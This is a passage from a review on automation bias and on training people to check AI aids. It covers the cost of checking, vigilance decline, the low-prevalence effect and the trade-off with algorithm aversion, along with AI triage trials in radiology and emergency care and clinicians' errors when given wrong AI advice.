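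L depends on whose loss is counted. Suppose a missed bleed is a loss of 100 to the patient and the hospital but only 10 to the radiologist. A radiologist who considered only that personal loss would check only if the software erred in more than 1 in 18 cases, and a lesson about automation bias wouldn't change that calculation.

The economic argument could also explain why Skitka's students relied on their aid despite doubting it. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes a similar view held by Wickens and Dixon, that operators know an aid is imperfect but choose to depend on it to save mental effort for other tasks, especially when busy.

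The economics paper *Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) formally models agents who plan for different situations but can process only a limited amount of information. They are unprepared for a situation if it is improbable, if the best action in it is unrelated to the best action in normal times, and if each agent gains more by acting as the others do. The failure of an automated aid often meets the first two conditions, but the third applies less obviously to an operator working alone.

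### Did people in the laboratory check too little?

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey replied that operators had checked less than an ideal operator would, as defined by a normative model. The strength of this reply depends on whether the model included the time and effort of checking.

The verification score in AutoCAMS, a simulated life-support system, does not account for the effort of checking, since a perfect score requires the laborious checks as well as the quick ones. Students mostly skipped the laborious ones, as people would if they were weighing the effort involved, so an imperfect score is not enough to show bias.

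Even so, the effort of checking probably justifies little of the over-reliance in these experiments, because laboratory aids fail often. The AutoCAMS aid gave one wrong diagnosis in 19. With the values used above for L, c and d, the benefit of checking such an aid would be more than nine times the effort.

The students did not know that rate in advance, but they had little evidence that the aid was nearly perfect. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, gives 1/(n + 2) after n cases without it. The estimated chance of an error is therefore one in 20 after 18 correct diagnoses, and it falls to the break-even point of one in 180 only after about 180 in a row. A radiologist could see that many cases in days, so the economic argument may justify more unchecked cases at work than in the laboratory. But a case counts only if the operator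 learns whether the aid was right, and an operator who has stopped checking often doesn't find out.

The gauge-monitoring experiments allow a better test because they show how much extra checking hurt performance on other tasks. People whose automation varied in reliability caught more than twice as many failures as people whose automation was constant, without doing measurably worse on their other tasks. Both groups' automation missed about the same number of malfunctions on average. The people with constant automation could apparently have caught many more failures with little effect on their other tasks, so saving effort does not explain most of their misses.

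*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) models a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks. The best division was the same however reliable the automation was.

A simplified version of the gauge task shows how this can be consistent with the formula, in which p determines whether a check is worthwhile. A malfunction that the automation missed stayed visible for ten seconds, so one glance every ten seconds was enough to catch them all, and looking more often would have caught no more. If one such glance is worthwhile, so is the next. The best schedule is therefore a glance every ten seconds whether the automation misses two malfunctions in ten minutes or seven, as long as both rates are above the break-even point. On this reasoning,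 people watched both the better and the worse automation too little, but they were not necessarily wrong to watch them equally.

When Bagheri and Jamieson applied their model to earlier experimental data, people with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than others. This supports Parasuraman and Manzey's reply, since these people fell short of a standard that does include costs. But they became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made them less efficient. Some of their poor monitoring may have come from inexperience at doing the tasks together, which more practice could reduce.

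### Lapses during a long watch

People who fully intend to check can still fail to keep checking. In an experiment the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer step around a blank clock face and reported its rare double steps. According to the research notes *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, they detected fewer of these after about half an hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

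Part of the decline can come from a change in how willing people are to report a signal. Signal detection theory distinguishes between sensitivity (how well a person can tell a signal from its absence) and threshold (how much evidence the person requires before reporting one). According to the same notes, Parasuraman showed in 1979 that people lose sensitivity during a watch only when the task both burdens their memory and presents events rapidly.

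Mackworth also found that telling people after each signal whether they had caught it could prevent the decline. This feedback is useful in a classroom, where the instructor knows the answers, but on an ordinary shift nobody can tell the operator right away about an error that nobody has found.

Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans because it conflicts with basic properties of the mind. If so, no course can produce an operator who never misses anything. But people without an aid have lapses too. In Thackray and Touchstone's radar experiment, it was the unaided students who slowed down by almost ten seconds over two hours. The decline in attention over time guarantees some errors, but it doesn't guarantee that people with an aid will make more of them than people without one.

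### Rare errors are harder to find

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with no time limit, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for weapons in simulated baggage X-rays. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the experimenters cut the share of bags containing a weapon from 50% to 1%. Each X-ray stayed on the screen until the person moved on, so people had time to find the weapon, unlike with Mackworth's brief double steps.

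Some professional searches involve even rarer targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

A good aid makes targets rarer among the cases it doesn't flag. In the invented hospital, 10% of all head scans show a bleed, but only ten of the 910 unflagged scans do, or about 1.1%. If the manufacturer improves the software so that it misses only one bleed, that bleed is among 901 unflagged scans. Radiologists who read every unflagged scan may therefore still miss a larger share of the bleeds there than they would have without the software.

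*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on what changes when targets become rare. People demanded much more evidence before reporting a target, with the average threshold rising by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices, which fits the earlier evidence that expertise does not protect people from over-reliance.

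The true shift may be smaller than 1.8. Small studies found larger shifts than big ones, a common sign that researchers publish striking results more readily. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria because data were missing. Still, their analysis predicts that new studies will also find a shift in this direction.

Some of the shift is good statistics. An ideal observer reports a target when the evidence favours its presence by a factor greater than

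(odds against a target) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

If misses and false alarms are equally harmful, the factor is 1 at 50% prevalence and 99 at 1% prevalence, where the observer should leave many faint targets unreported. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the factor at 1% prevalence is 1 again. Screeners' stricter threshold for rare targets is a mistake only to the extent that it is stricter than the relative harm of the two errors justifies, and training should correct only the excess.

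An aid's silence can raise the threshold too. Alberdi and colleagues studied computer-aided detection, in which software marks suspicious areas on mammograms. They suggest that a reader who would recall a patient for a moderately suspicious feature may wait to see whether the software marks it, and then not recall her if it doesn't. In an invented example, the reader thinks the feature has a 10% chance of being cancer. The software leaves 10% of cancers and 80% of harmless features unmarked. After the software stays silent, the chance of cancer is

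(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 1.4%.

The reader has looked at the image and weighed the absence of a software mark as evidence. If the feature is a cancer, an experimenter would still record an omission error, even though the reader did not use the software in place of thinking. The designers intended the marks only to draw attention, and the procedure forbade readers from using a missing mark as a reason to cancel a recall.

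An aid can also increase errors by producing too many false marks. Alberdi and colleagues point out that readers spend time explaining these marks to themselves and may then search the rest of the image less completely. Their study found that the software reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors. This harm could occur even when readers distrusted the software, so teaching them to distrust it more would not address the cause.

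### Training people to find rare targets

Researchers have had limited success in reducing the low-prevalence effect. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of them increased detection of the rare targets. That remedy gave people bursts of trials in which targets were common and they received feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

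The method later worked with newly trained airport screeners. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which the screeners examined five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many banned objects. Their detection improved in that set and stayed better in the fifth, when such objects were rare again.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among L shapes, with a T present on 10% of trials. Adding 50 trials with extra targets and feedback raised detection on the ordinary trials, whether the added trials were grouped together or scattered through the session. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so better detection of rare targets does not always require many more false alarms.

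But the benefit was narrow. When students had to look for both a T and an O, they got better at detecting each letter in proportion to how often it appeared in the extra trials. Eye tracking showed that their attention went more readily to shapes that resembled the letter they had been seeing, but they did not inspect more of the display. Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* describes an earlier experiment in which 16 volunteers learned to spot knives more efficiently, but the improvement did not carry over to knives of other sizes.

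Similarly, students who had practised with missed alarms still accepted a wrong diagnosis. In both kinds of task, people became better at finding what the instructor had shown them.

Ordinary feedback may make over-reliance worse. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the threshold for reporting a target rose much more in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, such feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. If the same applies to aids, practising on a realistic mix of cases with accurate feedback would mainly teach an operator that the aid is right. An instructor can avoid this by making the aid fail more often in training than at work, though trainees may then underrate the aid.

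Changing what people are asked to do has a much larger effect. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, experimenters asked people to pick the item most like the target on every trial, even when no target was there. This greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect without any training. But Becker and colleagues point out that a screener who picks an object in every bag has to do something about every bag. When other researchers added a second step, in which people judged whether the item they had picked was a target, the low-prevalence effect returned.

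One kind of training seems to improve sensitivity itself. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports that novices became better at telling bags with a threat from bags without one after they learned to recognise 14 categories of harmless objects, so that anything else would stand out. Because the novices did not learn to look for particular weapons, this training may be more useful against unfamiliar threats. The equivalent for an aid would be to teach operators thoroughly what a normal case looks like. That may not help when the aid's error looks normal, as the wrong take-off figures did to the Airbus crew.

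### Trading one error for another

An operator who can't get better at telling right advice from wrong can still make fewer commission errors by rejecting more of both. Researchers have measured the resulting error, algorithm aversion, in officer cadets who used AI advice. The following invented numbers show how much harm it can do.

In a simplified example, an aid gives advice on 1,000 items and is right on 950. Before training, operators accept 40% of its wrong advice and reject 5% of its right advice. Afterwards, they accept 20% of the wrong advice but reject 15% of the right advice. Every rejection of right advice causes an error, and every rejection of wrong advice prevents one.

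| Invented case | Wrong advice accepted, out of 50 | Right advice rejected, out of 950 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 20 | about 48 | about 68 |
| After the course | 10 | about 143 | about 153 |
| Accepting all advice | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The course halves automation bias and more than doubles total errors. An evaluation that counted only commission errors would call it a success.

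The operators have become more suspicious of the advice but no better at telling wrong advice from right. Signal detection theory measures that ability by d′ ("d-prime"). Here, the share of wrong advice rejected and the share of right advice rejected are each converted into standard deviations on a normal curve, and d′ is the first minus the second. Before the course, operators reject 60% of the wrong advice and 5% of the right, so d′ is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. Afterwards they reject 80% and 15%, so d′ is 0.84 − (−1.04), again about 1.9.

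The course prevented ten commission errors but led to 95 more rejections of correct advice, so it was worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice is more than 9.5 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice. That is easy to believe when the first error means a missed bleed and the second an unnecessary second reading. If the two errors are equally harmful, the operators rejected too much advice even before the course, since accepting all of it would have produced only 50 errors.

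With a d′ of 1.9, if accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally bad, the best policy is to reject advice only when the evidence against it is very strong. Operators would then accept about 73% of the wrong advice and reject less than 1% of the right advice, making about 42 errors in total. An experimenter who counted commission errors would find severe automation bias in these operators, even though they were making as few errors as their ability allowed. If accepting wrong advice were 19 times as bad as rejecting right advice, the best policy would be to accept about 17% of the wrong advice and reject about 17% of the right advice, which is close to what the course achieved.

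Real operators often reject too much of an aid's advice. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* describes a general finding that a person with an aid performs somewhere between the person alone and the aid alone. When the aid is better than the person, people using it usually do worse than the aid would alone, partly because some of them trust it too little. Teaching those people to be more suspicious would make this problem worse.

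A course that improves discrimination avoids this trade-off. If the invented operators learned to reject 80% of the wrong advice while still rejecting only 5% of the right advice, their d′ would rise to about 2.5 and they would make about 58 errors. Verification can improve discrimination when the evidence is decisive. In AutoCAMS, a complete check settles whether the diagnosis is right, so a student who checks more and takes in the readings can reject wrong advice without also rejecting good advice, though checking takes some time. A faint shadow on a mammogram may remain ambiguous however long the radiologist looks at it, which makes the trade-off much harder to avoid.

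### Which limits training could move

These reasons put different kinds of limit on training, and each bears on some standards of elimination more than others.

| Reason for a remainder | Kind of limit | Yardstick affected |
|---|---|---|
| A check can cost more than it saves | In principle, as long as checks have a cost and errors are rare enough | Zero-error and unaided |
| Nobody can attend perfectly for hours | In principle, if Sharpe is right | Zero-error |
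| People miss rare errors more often | Partly in principle, since a stricter threshold can be justified; the excess is a finding about people and training so far | Zero-error and unaided; justified-checking for the excess |
| Rejecting more wrong advice means rejecting more right advice | In principle for a given ability and ambiguous evidence; training may improve the ability | Zero-error |
| Practice with one failure does not prepare people for another | A finding about training tried so far | All three |
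| People open the right readings without taking them in | A finding about training tried so far | All three |

Training cannot reduce errors to zero, because no course can make every check worthwhile or every piece of evidence clear. It could teach people with an aid to catch the problems it overlooks as often as people working without one, but that may be the wrong target. Someone with a very reliable aid often has good reason to search less than someone without one, and will then miss more of the few problems the aid overlooks.

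None of these arguments rules out training people to check an aid as often as is justified. The evidence against it comes from courses that lasted minutes or hours and covered few kinds of failure, and from experiments that seldom defined how much checking was justified. Researchers could define it by awarding points for correct decisions and deducting points for each check. With the values used earlier, well-trained people would check an aid that errs once in 50 cases, rarely check one that errs once in 1,000, and start checking the second if it began to fail as often as the first.

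## How AI triage differs from monitoring a cockpit

Most of the evidence on training comes from people watching gauges or radar, or diagnosing faults in a simulated life-support system. A pilot follows one aircraft continuously and has to notice when something goes wrong, while a radiologist or nurse using AI triage makes hundreds of separate decisions about patients the software has already ranked. Some of these differences should make training more useful, and others less.

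### One X-ray's route through the system

Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, report a trial of AI triage at five English hospital trusts. The trial, called LungIMPACT, covered 93,326 chest X-rays requested by general practitioners and others in primary care. Each one went through five steps:

1. A radiographer takes the X-ray, and the hospital sends it to qXR, a commercial AI program.
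2. qXR looks for 29 types of abnormality and returns the image with suspicious areas marked and labelled.
3. If qXR suspects an abnormality, an alert appears on the worklist so that staff can read that X-ray first. The others wait their turn.
4. A radiologist, or a radiographer qualified to write reports, examines the X-ray with the marks available and writes the report.
5. If the report raises a suspicion of cancer, the patient has a CT scan and may go on to a cancer clinic.

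The marks were available every day, but the hospitals switched on the alerts in step 3 only on randomly chosen days. On days with alerts, the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34. But the median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without alerts, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis hardly differed (44 days against 46). Woznitza and colleagues think the hospitals lacked the capacity to act on the faster reports.

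Before the trial, all reporting staff were trained on the software's purpose, its types of finding, the worklist and the screen display. This training resembles the airline courses Wood examined, which explained what the automation did. The trial's description of the training does not mention over-reliance or practice with wrong outputs.

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used in three US emergency departments. The software uses a newly arrived patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and medical problems to estimate the risk of intensive care or death, emergency surgery and hospital admission. Within seconds it recommends a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 and shows the reasons, and the nurse then decides which level to assign. Patients at the most urgent levels see a doctor immediately, those at level 3 typically wait longer,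 and those at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast track for simpler problems. After the departments adopted the system, the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 24% to 35%, so more patients now depend on a low-urgency rating being correct.

### Where the two errors arise

An omission error starts in step 3, when the software doesn't flag an urgent case. This can do harm if nobody looks at the case in time, or if someone does but skims it because the software found nothing.

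Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, provide a way to estimate the delay. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has cleared more than 87 such devices. Take two of their settings, an average reading time (t) of 30 minutes and a single radiologist who is busy 80% of the time (b = 0.8). Suppose the software flags 14% of cases, so that flagged cases occupy 11.2% of the radiologist's time (h = 0.112). If cases arrive at random and the radiologist finishes each one before starting the next, the average waits are:

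| Patient | Formula | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| No triage | b × t ÷ (1 − b) | 120 minutes |
| Triage, flagged | b × t ÷ (1 − h) | 27 minutes |
| Triage, unflagged | b × t ÷ ((1 − b) × (1 − h)) | 135 minutes |

An urgent patient whom the software ranks low waits only 15 minutes longer than without triage, but the extra wait is almost an hour and a half if the radiologist is busy 95% of the time. In a department with enough staff to read everything the same day, skimming of unflagged cases is probably a greater danger than delay. If a department leaves unflagged cases until the next day, training on automation bias won't fix the delay.

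Software that reorders the list also saves more time than software that only sends notifications. According to a review of 38 studies summarised in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, reordering cut turnaround time by 44%, while notifications alone cut it by 8%. It is still an open question how to handle urgent cases that the software has moved down the list.

A case may also rank low because the software was not designed to detect that disease. In simulations by Mastrianni and colleagues, a device that detected blocked brain arteries delayed patients with bleeding around the brain. General-purpose AI models can similarly omit findings outside the task they are given. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four models written radiology cases that contained a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. The models mentioned the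 second finding almost every time when instructed to report everything significant, but in only 8% to 53% of cases when instructed to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule. Training can help here with little effort, because a hospital knows which diseases its device targets and can tell staff which ones they must find without it.

A nurse who accepts the AI's level 4 triage rating for a patient who is grey and sweating makes a commission error, as does a doctor who orders a CT scan because the software marked a harmless shadow.

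Whether a missed finding is an omission or a commission error depends partly on the display. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) tested X-ray software that shows no mark when it finds nothing. Other systems label such an X-ray "normal". A doctor who overlooks a collapsed lung makes an omission error with the first display and a commission error with the second. The difference matters for training because explaining automation bias to participants reduced only commission errors in Skitka's research, and practice with missed alarms did not protect people from wrong diagnoses. A "normal" label gives the doctor a statement to check, but it may do more to reassure than to prompt a check. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is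 normal.

### Comparing the two jobs

To measure how the differences between the jobs affect training, researchers would have to give comparable courses to people in both jobs. Without such an experiment, the effects on training in this table are inferences. The last column shows what researchers have measured.

| Feature | Cockpit | AI triage | Likely effect on training for triage | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
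| Competing tasks | Flying and radio compete with monitoring | The case is the main task | Practice in dividing attention helps less | Bias occurs in single tasks |
| Time per case | Continuous watch | Seconds or minutes | Mixed: a routine is easier to teach but harder to carry out | Reporting times |
| Cost of a check | Often a glance | A full reading or examination | Less effective | Reporting times only |
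| Independent evidence | Separate instruments | Often the same image or data | Less effective, except where the patient is present | Cancers after a clear expert re-reading |
| Rarity of errors | Very rare | False alarms common, misses rare | More effective for false alarms than for misses | Error rates |
| Feedback | Often during the flight | Months later or never | Benefit probably fades sooner | Time to diagnosis |
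| Plausibility of a wrong output | Another instrument often contradicts it | It may look like a right one | Less effective | Very little |

In the gauge-monitoring experiments, people missed failures mainly when they had other tasks to do. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a systematic review, found the bias in single tasks too, typically in diagnosis, where checking is complicated. A radiologist reading one X-ray at a time may therefore still be at risk. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with prescribing software, interruptions and more complex tasks did not affect the number of automation-bias errors. Thackray and Touchstone's students probably did well on their single task because comparing two altitudes is easy. For triage staff, learning to read the evidence well probably matters more than learning to share attention among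 tasks.

In AI triage, cases come one at a time, and a training course can build on that. Each new case is an obvious time to check, as the alarm was in AutoCAMS, whereas a pilot has to keep deciding when to look at a gauge. Staff could learn to form their own opinion of every X-ray before they turn on the AI's marks.

They may not have time, though. Triage nurses have three to five minutes to weigh a patient's complaints, vital signs and history, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. Radiologists may spend much less. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists in Singapore report 1,054 chest X-rays, first in order of arrival and later with an AI-sorted list and a tool that drafted reports. For X-rays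 that the software classed as normal, the median time from opening the image to finishing the report fell from two minutes to 12 seconds.

Some of that saving came from the drafting tool, and the radiologists had seen the same X-rays at least four weeks earlier. The researchers did not assess accuracy, so the faster reports may have been just as good. Still, 12 seconds is little time for an independent search. Training radiologists to search every such image in full would use up much of the time that the system saved.

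A longer look may not show whether the software is right either. A pilot can compare an alert with a separate instrument, but a radiologist checks the software against the same image it analysed. In LungIMPACT, experts re-read X-rays on which qXR and the report disagreed. They found nothing to act on in 21,511 of them, yet hospitals later diagnosed 57 lung cancers in that group. Some of those tumours may have been invisible on the X-ray or may have developed afterwards. Even a full check is therefore less likely to reveal an error in AI triage than in AutoCAMS. Training could raise that chance, but only for errors that are visible in the image.

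Emergency nurses have better evidence than pilots because the patient is in front of them. They can take a pulse again or ask another question. A colleague who only rereads the record learns less, because a mistyped pulse would mislead both the colleague and the software. The faulty beacon near Addis Ababa misled both the crew and their computer in the same way. Training can teach nurses which checks gather new evidence from the patient and which only repeat the software's inputs.

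### Common false alarms and hidden misses

Triage software is wrong much more often than an airliner's automation. Mastrianni and colleagues averaged the published figures for 12 FDA-cleared devices that detect blocked brain arteries and 12 that detect bleeding in the head. The devices for blocked arteries flagged 92% of patients with the condition and left 91% of the others unflagged. For bleeding, the figures were 94% and 93%. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review, found that AI tools ranked between 2% and 17% of primary care patients too low and between 8% and 29% too high.

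Frequent errors should help, since AutoCAMS students who had experienced one failure were much better at catching the next of the same kind. But staff mostly experience false alarms. When few patients have a disease, even accurate software produces more false alarms than misses, and each false alarm shows staff where to look for the evidence against it. The Singapore radiologists removed at least one of the software's findings from 47% of X-rays and added one to only 3%. These figures may mean only that the software marked too much and overlooked little. Either way, the radiologists' daily work gave them plenty of practice in rejecting marks and very little in finding what the software had missed.

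Repeated false alarms also encourage algorithm aversion. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* that such alarms erode trust and make clinicians less responsive to alerts. Staff who learn only from experience may therefore come to doubt the software when it raises an alarm and believe it when it is silent.

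Staff learn of a miss late, if at all. Among LungIMPACT patients who turned out to have lung cancer, the median time from X-ray to diagnosis was 38 days when both qXR and the report had called the X-ray abnormal, and 177 days when both had called it normal. By then the person who wrote the report has read thousands of other X-rays, and the patient may be under another department's care. Emergency medicine trainees have a similar difficulty, because feedback from their supervisors is often delayed or brief (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models in emergency medicine education*). If staff take six months to discover a failure, a course has to keep them careful for that long without help from experience.

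Officers who use AI to rank possible threats may get even less feedback than doctors do. A patient with a missed cancer will usually return to a hospital, but nobody may ever find out what a destroyed vehicle was carrying.

A wrong ranking can also look reasonable. Unlike the false fire message in the flight simulator, a low score for a seriously ill patient with normal vital signs conflicts with nothing on the screen. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that software may still make confident predictions about kinds of cases missing from its training data. Fan and colleagues note that language models' answers can appear sensible while contradicting a hospital's own triage rules.

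Some AI triage systems display reasons for their scores. If the reasons for a low score omit the patient's chest pain, an alert nurse may notice the omission, but a fluent explanation could also make a wrong score more convincing. Practice cases should therefore include plausible errors, because absurd ones would teach staff to catch only the errors they would have noticed anyway.

### Cases that can be read again

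The great advantage of triage is that many cases leave a record for someone else to judge. In LungIMPACT, qXR and the report disagreed about some finding on 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total. Experts re-read 26,505 of these and recommended some action on 4,994. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750, which appears to include the 1,756 X-rays that nobody re-read.)

Such a collection is excellent material for exposure training. An airline has to build a failure into a simulator, whereas a hospital can take real errors from its own archive, hide them in a practice list and show each person afterwards what they missed. It can also give people their own cases back within weeks, without waiting for a diagnosis. The trial showed that re-reading on this scale is possible, but the idea that it makes training more effective is still an inference.

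However, comparing the software's result with the report misses cancers that both called normal. Of the 558 people in the trial diagnosed with lung cancer, 33 had an X-ray that both qXR and the report had called normal. An over-reliant reader's omission errors would be among these cases. To find them, a hospital has to trace later diagnoses back to the original X-rays or have someone re-read a sample of unflagged ones. Like second readers, these audits can also catch errors directly, whatever training staff have had.

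Auditing helps less in emergency triage. The record includes the patient's pulse and temperature but not how ill the patient looked, so an auditor cannot fully repeat the nurse's decision. However, a nurse can re-examine a waiting patient before any harm is done.

### When a biased reviewer still does better

An invented example shows how much the remaining bias matters. A department sees 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are urgent. Its software flags 90% of urgent patients (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). It therefore flags 45 urgent patients and 95 others. The remaining 860 go into the low-priority pile, and five of them, or one in 172, are urgent.

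Suppose first that reviewers recognise every urgent patient the software flags, and that the software puts five of 50 urgent patients in the low-priority pile. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of those five misses 0.5 on average, while a biased reviewer who catches only 45% misses 2.75. A reviewer without the software who catches 90% of all 50 misses five on average, but only 0.5 of the five in the low-priority pile. The biased reviewer therefore does worse than the unaided reviewer on those five patients but misses fewer urgent patients overall, so patients as a whole are better off with the software.

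A department that never opened the low-priority pile would still miss only five cases. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* examines autonomous triage, which applies this principle by having software separate normal from abnormal X-rays without a radiologist.

All this depends on reviewers recognising every flagged urgent patient. In general, the software reduces the number of missed patients if

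s × f + (1 − s) × r > u,

where s is the software's sensitivity, f and r are the shares of flagged and unflagged urgent patients that the reviewer catches, and u is the share that a reviewer catches without the software.

| Invented case | s | f | r | Urgent patients missed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software (u = 90%) | – | – | – | 5 |
| Careful reviewer | 90% | 100% | 90% | 0.5 |
| Biased reviewer | 90% | 100% | 45% | 2.75 |
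| Biased reviewer, less sensitive software | 80% | 100% | 45% | 5.5 |
| Biased reviewer, flags make no difference | 90% | 90% | 45% | 7.25 |

With the biased reviewer, the advantage disappears if the software's sensitivity falls below about 82%, or if the reviewer catches fewer than 95% of flagged urgent patients. It also disappears if people without the software would have caught more than 94.5% of urgent patients.

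Flags improve detection, though probably not to 100%. Cırıl and colleagues showed 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye X-rays, first without the software's marks and then with them. Before seeing the marks, the physicians identified 55% of subtle collapsed lungs. Afterwards, they had either identified the condition or ordered a CT scan in 85% of these cases. The physicians had initially answered that there was no collapsed lung in 339 cases. In 128 of those, they still ordered no scan after seeing a correct mark. All of the software's outputs were correct, so the experiment did not test how physicians respond to wrong ones.

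The LungIMPACT figures happen to resemble the worst row of the table. qXR classified the X-rays of 503 of the 558 cancer patients (90%) as abnormal. Staff reported 450 of those 503 as abnormal (89%), but only 22 of the 55 that qXR had classified as normal (40%). We can't tell from the trial how much of this gap, if any, is automation bias. Tumours that software misses are often hard for people to see too, and qXR's marks were available throughout the trial, so nobody knows how many of the 55 the same staff would have caught without them.

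A low r can also come from understaffing rather than bias. A reviewer who catches 90% of the urgent patients they look at, but gets through only half of the pile in time, also ends up with an r of 45%.

Where bias is the cause, a course that raised r from 45% to 90% would find 2.25 more urgent patients per 1,000. If the extra care took one minute for each of the 860 unflagged patients, each additional urgent patient found would take more than six hours of work. Raising f from 90% to 100% would find 4.5 more urgent patients per 1,000, and with an extra minute for each of the 140 flagged patients, each one found would take about half an hour.

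The software flags nine urgent patients for every one it leaves in the low-priority pile. A fall of one percentage point in f therefore cancels a rise of nine points in r. If the same course made reviewers so suspicious of the software that they caught 95% of flagged urgent patients instead of all of them, the course's entire benefit would be lost.

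## Errors by clinicians and officer cadets who use AI advice

Most of the evidence on training so far comes from pilots and students, but researchers have also given wrong computer advice to radiologists, family doctors, radiographers and army officer cadets. Their training includes radiology residencies, which teach doctors to read images, and AI-literacy courses, which teach how AI systems work and where they fail. Skill at the task seems to give some protection against wrong advice. The benefit of AI-literacy courses is harder to judge because the main trial gave the course to every participant.

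### Mammograms with missing and misleading advice

In an experiment that Alberdi and colleagues published in 2004, professional film readers read mammograms to decide which women to recall. One group had the output of computer-aided detection software, and another read the same films without it. When the software had left a cancer unmarked, readers who had its output detected the cancer 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers who did not.

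These were omission errors by people doing their own job, and the second group, who worked without the software, provides a baseline. For every 100 such cancers, the readers with software missed 25 more than the unaided readers did, despite their professional training. However, the set contained an unusually large share of cancers that the software had got wrong, so the figures don't give an error rate for ordinary screening.

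Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested commission errors by giving 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced readers chose the correct category about 80% of the time and very experienced readers 82%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for inexperienced readers and 46% for very experienced readers.

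Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Automation bias explains only part of the drop in accuracy, because the drop is measured against cases with correct suggestions rather than cases with no suggestion. Inexperienced readers did almost as well as experts when the suggestions were correct, so the suggestions had probably raised their accuracy well above what they could achieve alone. Part of their drop is therefore due to losing that help.

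In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI comes from single studies or limited designs and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. This conclusion is fair about the size of the effect, but the two mammography experiments found effects in the same direction.

### Twenty hours of AI literacy

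Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI-literacy course. The course covered what large language models (the technology behind chatbots) can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate a model's output critically. Skitka's students, by comparison, had heard a few minutes of explanation.

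Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered, while the others received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants chose to look at the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

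Physicians who received flawed AI recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8 to 20. The leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases for physicians who received flawed recommendations and 90.5% for the others.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the group that received flawed advice gave the correct leading diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases where the advice was flawed. The effect was probably larger among physicians who read the advice, since the averages also include some who never consulted ChatGPT and so could not be misled by it.

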